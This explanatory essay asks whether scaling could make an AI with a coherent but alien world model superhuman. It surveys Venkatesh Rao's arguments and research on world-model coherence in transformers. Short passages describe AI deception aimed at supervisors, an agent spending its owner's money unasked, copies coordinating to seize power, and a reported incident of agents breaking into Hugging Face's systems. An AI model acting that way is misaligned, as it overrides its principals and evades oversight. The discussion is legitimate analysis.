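# Could scaling turn an AI with a coherent but alien model of the world into a superhuman agent?

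## Where the question comes from and what it asks

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what follows from a situation and, if the system acts, from an action. People have one, which is how they know that a glass pushed off a table will probably break. An AI that learns from data forms its own world model, which may not match ours. The model can be coherent, meaning that it treats a situation the same way however it came about and distinguishes between different situations. It can also be alien: it may encode the world differently from how people do, lead to different conclusions about what the world is like, or cover other parts of it.

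Roughly, an agent chooses actions by their consequences, so that it reaches a goal in varied circumstances. Compared with skilled people, a superhuman agent reaches goals more reliably, completes longer tasks, or works in more domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has only the first of these advantages, and only in one game. Scaling means increasing a system's parameters, training data or compute (the amount of calculation) while keeping the method the same. Could scaling take a system with a coherent but alien world model from below the human level of agency to above it, and what would the training data have to contain for that to happen?

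### Networks, training and the dials

The systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the multipliers and a few other adjustable numbers, which together are called the network's parameters.

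Language models begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. If the network gave the actual next piece a probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with more text. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, describe this as compressing enormous quantities of text, from epic poetry to mathematics. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

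In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The reward might come from winning a game, or from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Training changes the system's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation.

A trained model can also use more or less computation for each answer. It can use more by writing out intermediate steps, which become part of its input, before it replies. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, compares this with slow, deliberate thought in people, which takes more effort and can give much better answers.

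Someone who wants a stronger system therefore has several dials to turn:

- the number of parameters
- the amount of training data
- the compute for pretraining, which grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data
- the compute for reinforcement learning
- the compute for each answer

Giving a model more reinforcement learning counts as scaling, but adding it to a model that has had none is, strictly speaking, a change of method. The case for scaling at all is largely historical. *Human-Pilled* (O'Reilly, 2026) summarises "The Bitter Lesson", a well-known 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, as saying that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that scale with computation beat methods built on human expertise by a large margin. That history is a good reason to bet on scalable methods, but it doesn't establish how far they can go.

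### Rao's five premises

In the 2022 essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao argued that scaling up the AI of the day, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and image generator DALL-E 2, could not turn it into a superhuman agent. The essay is mainly a critique of fears about AI. Rao accepts some fears, such as a wrong diagnosis from an X-ray or a faulty update that disables a fleet of cars, as ordinary engineering risks. He rejects what he calls hyperanthropomorphic projection, by which he means crediting machines with "super" versions of traits, such as intelligence, intention and sentience, that people perceive in themselves and barely understand.

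Much of the essay is about the misuse of those words. Underneath is an argument about what a powerful agent needs and where it could get it, and that argument comes down to five premises:

1. A powerful agent needs a coherent model of the world that separates the agent itself from everything else.
2. Such a model can grow only from "worldlike" data, meaning data structured enough by one world for the learner to separate itself from that world.
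3. The text and images of the internet are not worldlike, so they yield at best a dreamlike model.
4. More parameters or more compute strengthen what a system already has and do not supply what it lacks.
5. Even with the right data, agency levels off near the human level.

The last of these comes from Rao's replies to comments, the rest from the essay itself.

Rao models the separation of self from world on a growing child. By about age five, in his account, a child has an "I" with intentions inside a physical boundary and is convinced that a world exists outside it. The child sorts perceptions between the two, has maps of both, and recognizes that some things in the world have minds. Rao means these as the structure of the child's experience, not as beliefs the child could state. Without that structure, the self would fall back into something like the "blooming, buzzing confusion" that the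 psychologist William James attributed to infants. As evidence for the list, Rao offers his own case, which he acknowledges is a sample of one.

According to Rao, children can learn to tell themselves apart from the world because the world exists and really does divide into self and other. The data from sight and touch are highly structured. Within reach, people perceive in three dimensions. Farther out they can only look, but the view shifts predictably as they move. Clouds and distant mountains keep a little depth. Between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 kilometres away there is no direct sensation, and from the Moon outwards everything looks flat. These differences all follow distance, and a learner that exploits this pattern can eventually draw a boundary around its richest sensations and treat what lies inside as itself. A robot gets data of this kind because it is situated (it has a position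 in space and time, and a boundary) and embodied (it consists of matter that it acts to protect or extend). Rao presents this as one route to worldlike experience and allows that there may be others.

Rao argues that internet data are not about a world in the way an infant's visual field is. A system trained on them might pick up some sense of time from the order in which the data arrive, but no sense of space, distance, bodies or physics. He then considers the objection that such a system might build a fictional world of its own, one that lacks distance but is coherent in other ways, as an example of what the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling has called "alt intelligence". This is very close to the idea of a coherent but alien world model. Rao grants that a system might do this, and even that it could be dangerous in the way a person with psychosis can be. But he puts its agency below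 the human level, because the data do not admit "an efficient and elegant fit" to a worldlike experience. Experiments can bear on this claim because it is about data and learning, but Rao cites none.

Rao argues against the dials by analogy. Solid objects grade into clouds of vapour, and a believer in ghosts might extend the series to ectoplasm, but the series is no evidence that ectoplasm exists. Similarly, Rao argues, increases in the number of parameters, or in the number of moves a program can look ahead, are no evidence that "superintelligence" lies further along the line. This is a fair criticism of careless extrapolation, but it does not establish the fourth premise, that scaling will not supply the missing parts, because a bad inference can still have a true conclusion.

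Rao says that if he wanted to build such an agent, he would feed the system vast amounts of data with the structure of sensory experience, enough to induce an "I", and only then turn the knobs up to "Super 11". He thinks this is about as likely to work as we are to discover that ghosts are real. He gives no calculation for that estimate, and he had already called this worldlike route "much more promising" than training on the internet.

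### The claim about experience and the claim about capability

Rao requires that there be something it is like to be the system, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous by asking what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao means that the system has a coherent quality of experience. He ties this quality closely to the data, writing that experience is worldlike exactly to the extent that there is something it is like to be the one who has it. For Rao, an AI worth fearing in a special way would have to meet this condition first and then exceed people in some trait.

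For the sake of argument, Rao assumes that computation can produce experience, and he supports the assumption with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon, and engineers build an identical silicon brain from scratch. The experiment asks whether the converted salamander loses its experience along the way, and whether the one built from scratch has any. Rao finds no good reason to insist on any particular answer, so he stays open to the possibility that a computer could have experience at a salamander's level. He chose a salamander because its intelligence is modest, and on this view experience has little to do with how intelligent a system is.

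That last point makes it odd to require experience for superhuman agency, and the argument does not need this requirement. With experience included, the argument is that superhuman agency requires experience, experience requires a world model with a self in it, such a model requires worldlike data, and internet data are not worldlike. Therefore no system trained on internet data becomes a superhuman agent, whatever its size. The conclusion still follows if we remove experience and say directly that superhuman agency requires a world model with a self in it. Researchers can then test each step by looking at what systems learn and do, without having to settle what it is like to be GPT-3.

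The deletion removes Rao's support for the link between agency and a self, which was that a trait such as intelligence can belong only to something that has experience. He had likened a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of blue. The link now needs independent support, and his own thermostat example weakens his case. He accepts, without asking whether there is anything it is like to be a thermostat, that a device that holds a room at 68°F has a simple kind of intention. He would reply that nobody has shown general intelligence to be the same sort of thing on a larger scale. That is a fair objection, but it concerns capability rather than experience.

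Some critics of the essay made the same separation by describing the worrying behaviour without referring to experience. In their terms, a network has a goal if it has learned an internal representation of outcomes that went with high reward across many tasks, and its policy favours actions that lead to those outcomes. It deceives if it behaves well only where its supervisors can check. If a language model is told that a colleague has died, its behaviour will show whether it can find a florist's website, look up the family's address and send flowers with its owner's credit card. These critics accepted that Rao might be right about the practical side, and that an AI without an accurate, physically grounded model of the world might keep running into obstacles, though it could still break things while trying.

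Others pointed to search. Evolution has no experience or intentions, yet it occasionally produces a virus that brings human societies to a halt. Similarly, a computer with absurdly large resources, say 10^100,000 operations, could simulate the effect of every possible robot design on the present world and print the one whose effects best match some target. The design would be extremely effective, including at persuading people to build it, and no mind need be involved. Powerful effects therefore don't require experience. They may still require an accurate world model, because the imagined computer simulates the present world correctly, and Rao says a system trained on the internet lacks such a model. Little follows about real networks either, since they cannot search everything and must have learned where to look.

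### If the right training is all that is missing

An obvious reply to Rao's positive proposal is that if a powerful agent needs worldlike training, perhaps in a robot body, people can provide it, and somebody eventually will if no other route exists. Having a body would not prevent copying either, since a developer could run the trained system in a simulated one. A reader asked Rao under the essay whether he thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to.

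Rao mostly answered no. He called even his own proposed pathway full of massively unlikely developments, though he conceded that "forever" is a long time. He thought any AI that did come out of it would be a matter for ordinary engineering risk management, and that living with it would be more like living with sharks or the COVID-19 virus than with a god. His reason is the fifth premise, that agency, measured against the difficulty of the real world, is not a linear function of computation, so an agent with a hundred times a human's computing power is not a hundred times as effective. He thinks the gains from more computation level off and that people are already near that point, which may be part of why evolution has not produced anything smarter.

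Rao's answer claims that returns to computation diminish and that they level off at about human ability. The first claim is easy to accept, but returns could fall steadily and still carry a system far past people before they ran out. Rao supports the second, stronger claim only with the remark about evolution, though the need to feed a brain and fit it through a birth canal would explain the same fact equally well, and a data centre has neither constraint.

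Another reader objected that an AI would not need to be cleverer than a person. An individual can't seize a government mostly because it is hard to coordinate with other people without getting caught, but a program can coordinate with exact copies of itself. Rao had already complained that such scenarios rely too heavily on phrases like "instant self-replication", and he replied that everything specific in this one fell within normal risk management, as reactor meltdowns do. He added that debate between the two sides was largely futile and that he had written the essay to mark the limits of his own interest. The point about copies still holds, because a thousand agents working together could exceed the limits of any one of them. On long or very broad tasks, they might well outdo skilled people even if no single agent did.

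### What Rao has changed since 2022

Rao's opinion of AI safety as a field has hardly changed. In 2023 he still called its usual way of framing the problem "not even wrong", and the subtitle of his September 2026 post "EA Safety" is a jab at the effective altruism movement: "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." He has, however, changed his mind a good deal about the premises themselves.

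The earliest shift concerned text. After users reported intense conversations with "Sydney", Microsoft Bing's chatbot, Rao wrote in *Text is All You Need* (2023) that text alone is enough to produce personhood, without a body, physical intuition or consciousness. By personhood he meant only a system's capacity to get people to sincerely treat it as a person and feel that it treats them as one in return. He still thought that text could not produce doubt, which requires a sense that one's words may fail to match the world, and he still argued for embodiment in "the fullest kind of AI". This change left the argument about agency mostly intact, since being treated as a person is not the same as reaching goals.

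Rao went further in an essay from about early 2024. He wrote that he had not thought scaling particularly important a couple of years before, but now considered it the main engineering task in AI. He also wrote that "monolithic scaling is doomed", meaning training ever larger single models with ever more compute and data. He compared this to building a skyscraper from brick, and he thought the equivalent of reinforced concrete would be large numbers of agents that learn by trial and error and coordinate with one another. He had never insisted on a robot, and he now explained that a program in a data centre could be embodied without one, because it can have a boundary made of information, which memory protection and encryption defend. He also described the missing ingredient differently. An agent has to live in real time and experiment, he argued, because the knowledge it needs is not in the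 historical record at all. This complaint is more precise than the one about dreamlike data, and it applies to a film archive or a physics textbook as much as to the internet.

Rao expected monolithic scaling to fail at a size the industry was fast approaching. Farrell and Shalizi note that by autumn 2026, AI agents were solving major open problems in mathematics. This counts against Rao to the extent that the progress came from larger models rather than from many agents working together, the approach he had recommended.

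Rao made the change that matters most for his first premise on 31 August 2026, in the section of his newsletter reserved for AI-assisted writing. He was responding to an incident that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rao compared the agents to QT, a robot in Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Reason" that runs a solar power station flawlessly while believing that the station's energy converter is a god. He used the term "QT effect" for cases where a system acts competently through a story that badly misdescribes why its actions work. The agents had wrongly convinced themselves that a hidden scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and they organised a great deal of capable work around that mistake. Rao concluded that autonomous planning "clearly occurred", that the agents had organised themselves to a nontrivial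 degree, and that nobody had shown that they had invented a final goal of their own.

In 2022 he expected a dreamlike model to produce something less than human agency. By 2026 he was describing language-model agents with a partly imaginary picture of their situation as "extremely capable hackers". The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what the model is wrong about. Asimov's robot knows what happens when it adjusts the controls, even though it is mistaken about where it came from and whom it serves.

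## When a learned model of the world is coherent

The world model of Asimov's robot is coherent, at least about the controls, but not entirely true. A system's history is everything it has received so far, such as the moves of a game, the turns of a taxi ride or the words of a text. The state is whatever in the present situation affects what can happen next. A world model is coherent if it makes the same predictions after histories that lead to the same state, and different predictions about at least one possible continuation after histories that lead to different states. A model could easily meet the first condition alone by predicting the same thing after every history, or the second alone by predicting something different after every history.

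### Two routes to one corner

Suppose a taxi in a city with a square grid of streets can get from its starting corner to corner C by driving either east and then north, or north and then east. A coherent model has to allow the same onward routes after both. If it allows "north, north" after "east, north" but not after "north, east", it treats C as two different corners.

Driving east twice takes the taxi to a different corner, D. The taxi can go north or east from D, just as it can from C, so the next turn alone doesn't distinguish the two corners. But one block north of D the street becomes one-way southbound, so the taxi can go north twice from C but not from D. A coherent model has to reflect this difference, and a test that checks one turn at a time won't detect it.

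The idea comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. If the histories fall into a finite number of groups, each containing all the histories equivalent to one another, the simplest machine that recognises the legal sequences has exactly one state for each group. Researchers can therefore identify the states of such a world using only the legal continuations of each history.

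Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the theorem into a test for neural networks. L_W(q) is the set of continuations that are legal from state q in the real world W, and L_m(s) is the set that the network m allows after history s. The network has recovered the world if L_m(s) = L_W(q) for every history s that leads to q. Networks give almost every continuation some tiny probability, so in practice a step counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%.

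Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole world if it always gets the set of legal next steps exactly right, but getting it nearly right doesn't guarantee this. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

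### Reading a board or a map out of a network

The early experiments instead examined the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it runs). They used a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact about the world from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

The best-known case is Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise, and probes could recover the contents of the board from its activations.

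*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network and found that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, could read the board well if it labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. So a probe can fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. It reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the game without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar features.

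In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for the same kind of thing in models trained on ordinary text. They ran names through base Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, saved the activations at the end of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. If A contains the activations and Y the true values, the probe is the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where the second term discourages large weights. In *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori calls the predicted positions of landmarks a pretty good atlas. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looked for curved representations in the smallest of these Llama 2 models, using 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and found them for both time and space.

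These results are evidence against the idea that text can't convey anything about space. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the network. The network might not use it, and might still make different predictions after two routes that lead to the same place.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested the predictions directly. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a sequence of its origin, its destination, compass directions and an end marker. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next item in these sequences.

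One network learned from 2.9 million shortest paths. Another learned from 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which the team randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks. The first network had 89 million parameters, and the others had 1.5 billion each.

The networks did very well by ordinary standards. For new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A probe could usually recover the taxi's location from the activations.

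The new metrics were stricter. To test compression, the team chose two routes that led to the same corner and had the same destination, then sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after the first route. The pair passed only if the network also allowed all 30 after the second. To test distinction, the team took two states and compared the continuations that the network allowed from only one of them with those that the real map allows from only one. Precision is the share of the network's set that is also in the map's set, and recall is the share of the map's set that is also in the network's.

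| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. It also had the most training data, which could explain part of its advantage. But variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, because the network trained on the noisy set scored no better on compression than the one trained on plain shortest paths, even though it was larger and had about 14 times as much data.

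The team also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only where a route required one. Some streets on this map were labelled northwest but ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. When the team instead drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, it was much closer to the real Manhattan.

Then they added detours by replacing the network's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, with another legal turn. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path network's share of legal routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk network's share was still 97% when half the turns were detours, and 74% when three quarters were.

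The same metrics separated two of Li's Othello networks that had looked about equally good on the older tests. On compression, the network trained on championship games scored 0.00, while the one trained on synthetic games, with legal moves chosen at random, scored 0.98. The synthetic-game network also scored 0.99 and 1.00 on the two distinction measures. When the team replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic-game network's. Training a network to predict the next move can therefore produce an almost perfectly coherent model. Championship games are probably worse training data because good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow.

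### Planetary orbits

A stricter test is whether a network uses the states of the world to generalise from new information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version an inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A learner's inductive bias is how it tends to generalise when the data leave several options open. If a network has a model of the Othello board and learns a new fact about one game, it should extend that fact to other games that reached the same board position.

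For a world with a finite number of states, the probe works as follows. The researchers invent a task by assigning 0 or 1 to each state at random, train the network briefly on 100 examples, and record its answers for other histories. They repeat this with 100 invented tasks and compute two measures:

- R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, measures how often the network gives the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state.
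- D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, measures how often it gives different answers for two histories that lead to different states.

Even a perfect learner would give two different states the same answer half the time, since the assignments are random. The researchers therefore rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

The state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which are all continuous quantities. The researchers compared the network's answers with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the oracle gives similar answers for two histories, the network should too.

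A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of coordinates for it to continue. Its predictions for unseen solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). But when probed, it showed little tendency to generalise according to the Newtonian state.

In Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict the size of this force, then ran a computer search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the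 predictions of a learner that had the true state.

A possible objection to this setup is that the planets were so light compared with their suns that a planet's mass barely affected its path, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two sample forces from each test sequence, which fixed the masses' contribution and left only distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, and it did about as badly.

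In Othello, the transformer's moves were legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An identical network not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. One reason for the trained network's low scores was that trained networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network further to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

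Pretraining still helped a good deal on some new tasks. In predicting which colour had more discs, the transformer was 96% accurate with pretraining and 75% without it. So a network can score poorly on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something useful about the board.

### Why good predictors can be incoherent

The next step usually depends on only a small part of the state. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two routes to the same corner, the random-walk network passed every time, but it failed half the time when they compared longer continuations. A network can therefore reach a very low training error while confusing states whose differences affect only the steps further ahead.

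The design of transformers may make this worse. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, note that a transformer can look up any earlier part of its input whenever it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to form a belief state, a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to predicting the future. They compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the sky accurately but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to the Earth as at other times.

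Teoh and colleagues also prove that a network's internal state must be a belief state if the network predicts the next item correctly and its next internal state depends only on its current internal state and that item. Ordinary training enforces only the first condition.

A more general argument is that more than one rule always fits the data. Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, points out that many programs can produce the same pattern, so a network can fit the pattern without finding the program behind it. This is true of any learner, including a scientist. The important question is which programs a training method favours, and Krishnan grants that reasoning steps, tools and meaningful rewards can push models towards better ones.

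### A good map and a lost driver

The Manhattan study inferred from bad routes that the map was bad, but a driver with an excellent map will also make wrong turns after losing track of where the car is. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network to find out which problem it had.

They found a good map in the network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. To check that the network used this information, they edited the activations to represent the taxi at another intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials. The activations also encoded the streets. Given the current activations and a turn, a probe identified the correct next intersection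 89% of the time. The network also represented the direction of the destination. Without this representation, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great trouble reaching distant places.

The trouble arose because the network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with about 250 important dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the representation of a wrong intersection can outweigh it and lead to an illegal turn. This happens mostly late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

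The compression failures have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that went on to fail. The mistakes came during the long continuations that followed. When the researchers artificially strengthened the position signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

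The grouping of states by legal moves also has a more favourable explanation. In the random-walk network, intersections with the same exits have similar representations. Confusing two of them often does no immediate harm, because the same moves are legal at both. Such grouping can exist alongside an accurate map and may even make the network more robust.

This mostly changes the explanation of why the random-walk network fails. The network is still incoherent as defined here, because its predictions differ after two routes to the same corner. But making a network use its map reliably is probably easier than giving it a map. The original criticism still applies to the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, from which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively.

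The standard may also be too strict, since a pair fails if even one of 30 continuations is disallowed. A human driver might not do much better. But the strictness matters less for the shortest-path networks, because their performance collapses after a few detours, which shows the same weakness in a task that people handle easily.

Changes in training help. Teoh and colleagues trained a network on the random walks for six passes instead of one and got a compression score of 0.65. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the score rose to 0.71, and the share of legal routes under heavy detours rose from 85% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training networks to predict several steps at once improves compression and detour results, even on the shortest-path data. The extra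 passes count as scaling, but the new training objectives are changes in method.

### What went wrong with the orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. The original study had cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. The network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so poorly. In its representation, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly have calculated a force that depends on distance.

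Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. A network with access to the previous 100 positions learned the geometry of the orbit, as in Kepler's description of the planets, and linear probes recovered quantities such as the length and width of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). A network with access to only two positions represented the force instead, as in Newton's description (R² of about 0.999). The first network's model may be coherent even though it isn't the one the researchers had in mind.

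A generic transformer can represent Newtonian forces if it gets suitable inputs and sees a short enough stretch of the past. But Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which can't show whether a network would apply Newton's law to a new task. They also trained their networks on a simplified version of the original data. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian network, so training for accuracy alone would not have produced the Newtonian one.

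### Large language models and the effect of size

Most of these networks are small and model only one narrow domain, so the results may not carry over to large language models. But Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats, where the state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a fully specified answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. When two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

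Larger models from the same family did somewhat better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.25 on compression and 0.57 on distinction recall, compared with 0.18 and 0.23 for the version with 8 billion. Compression rose from 0.21 to 0.53 between the Qwen 1.5 models with 72 and 110 billion parameters, but recall didn't improve. All of these models are now several generations old, and each score comes from only 100 samples.

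The orbit study included a small test of three newer models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave them the path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining numbers. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models. The test is weak evidence about what the models had learned, because it covered only five solar systems and the models were not trained further. But it suggests that a model can have a law in its training data and still fail to apply it unprompted.

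Better coherence scores can also be misleading. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) tested whether small language models contradict themselves by accepting both a statement and its negation. A model can avoid every such contradiction by giving both a probability of one half or less, which requires no reasoning. In a comparison of Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the larger one looked more coherent and was more accurate when it committed to an answer, but it committed much less often. A world model that makes one prediction for everything has the same problem, because it treats each situation consistently only by hardly distinguishing between situations.

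Size has a more visible effect on how much of the world a model covers. The 2025 blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* shows maps made by asking language models, one pair of coordinates at a time, whether a location is land or water. The map from the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, showed land everywhere. The map from the 7-billion-parameter model had rough blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and Africa and South America became recognisable in maps from larger models.

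Readers objected that the training data must include many tables of coordinates. The post's author replied that a model that had only memorised places should draw spikes of land around cities, whereas the small models drew smooth continents. That is a good argument against pure memorisation, but these maps measure accuracy more than coherence. A reader suggested a better test of coherence: describe the same points by their distance north and east of Paris, and see whether the map stays the same.

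Two studies suggest that, within a single domain, a larger network won't necessarily be more coherent if its data or training objective stays the same, though neither is a broad survey of scaling. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower random-walk network stayed on the streets more often than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (97% of rides against 91%) and coped better with detours, although their compression scores were about the same. Liu and colleagues found that widening the representations stopped improving the network's map of space almost immediately. More data helped, with diminishing returns, and using fewer bins helped far more.

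### What this means for Rao's third premise

Networks can learn about space from sequences alone. One that received only lists of moves formed an almost perfectly coherent model of an Othello board, and one that received only compass directions formed an accurate map of Manhattan, though it used the map unreliably. Language models have also learned a fair amount of geography from text. Part of Rao's case for calling models trained on internet data dreamlike was that such data offer no sense of space or distance, which is wrong as a general claim about learning from sequences.

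Rao could reply that the move lists and taxi routes each came from a single world with fixed rules, while the internet mixes many sources, including fiction and mistakes. The tests don't rule out this objection. An atlas inside a language model is far from a coherent model of everything the text is about, and the direct measurements on language models gave poor results even for three people and three chairs. None of the experiments tested whether a network can separate itself from its world, which Rao thought worldlike data had to make possible.

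## The ways in which a coherent model can be alien

The networks trained on planetary orbits learned different models of the same planets, one built on Kepler's ellipses and the other on Newton's forces. Coherent models can therefore differ from one another, and from the human one, in encoding, content and coverage. Encoding is the form in which a model represents facts. For example, 48 and XLVIII are two encodings of the same number. Content is what a model implies about the world, including which patterns in it are real. Coverage is which parts of the world a model predicts well and which it predicts badly.

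Two models can encode the same content differently and both be right, whereas a difference in content means at least one is wrong. Suppose one model summarizes a situation as a list of numbers z and predicts f(z). A second model holds g(z) instead, where g is a reversible scrambling of the numbers. It can unscramble them and apply f, so it makes exactly the same predictions, however strange its numbers look. The encoding can still make a calculation harder. Multiplying XLVIII by XIX is harder than multiplying 48 by 19, and the orbit networks did badly when their coordinates hid which points were close together.

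A gap in a model's coverage is an error only if the model fills it with guesses without marking them as guesses. But if two models predict different outcomes for the same situation, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the human one. Rao put the agency of a coherent but alien system below the human level. That conclusion requires the system to be not just strange but also wrong, or uninformed, about something its goals depend on.

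### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer with a very alien encoding. They had trained it to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums. It memorised these first and much later began to get the rest right too, so it must have found a general method.

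The network turns each number into an angle and works with the cosine and sine of that angle. An ordinary clock is enough to show how this works. Each hour takes up 30°, so 9 sits at 270°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 sits at 150°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
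- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°, which is the position of 2 on the clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

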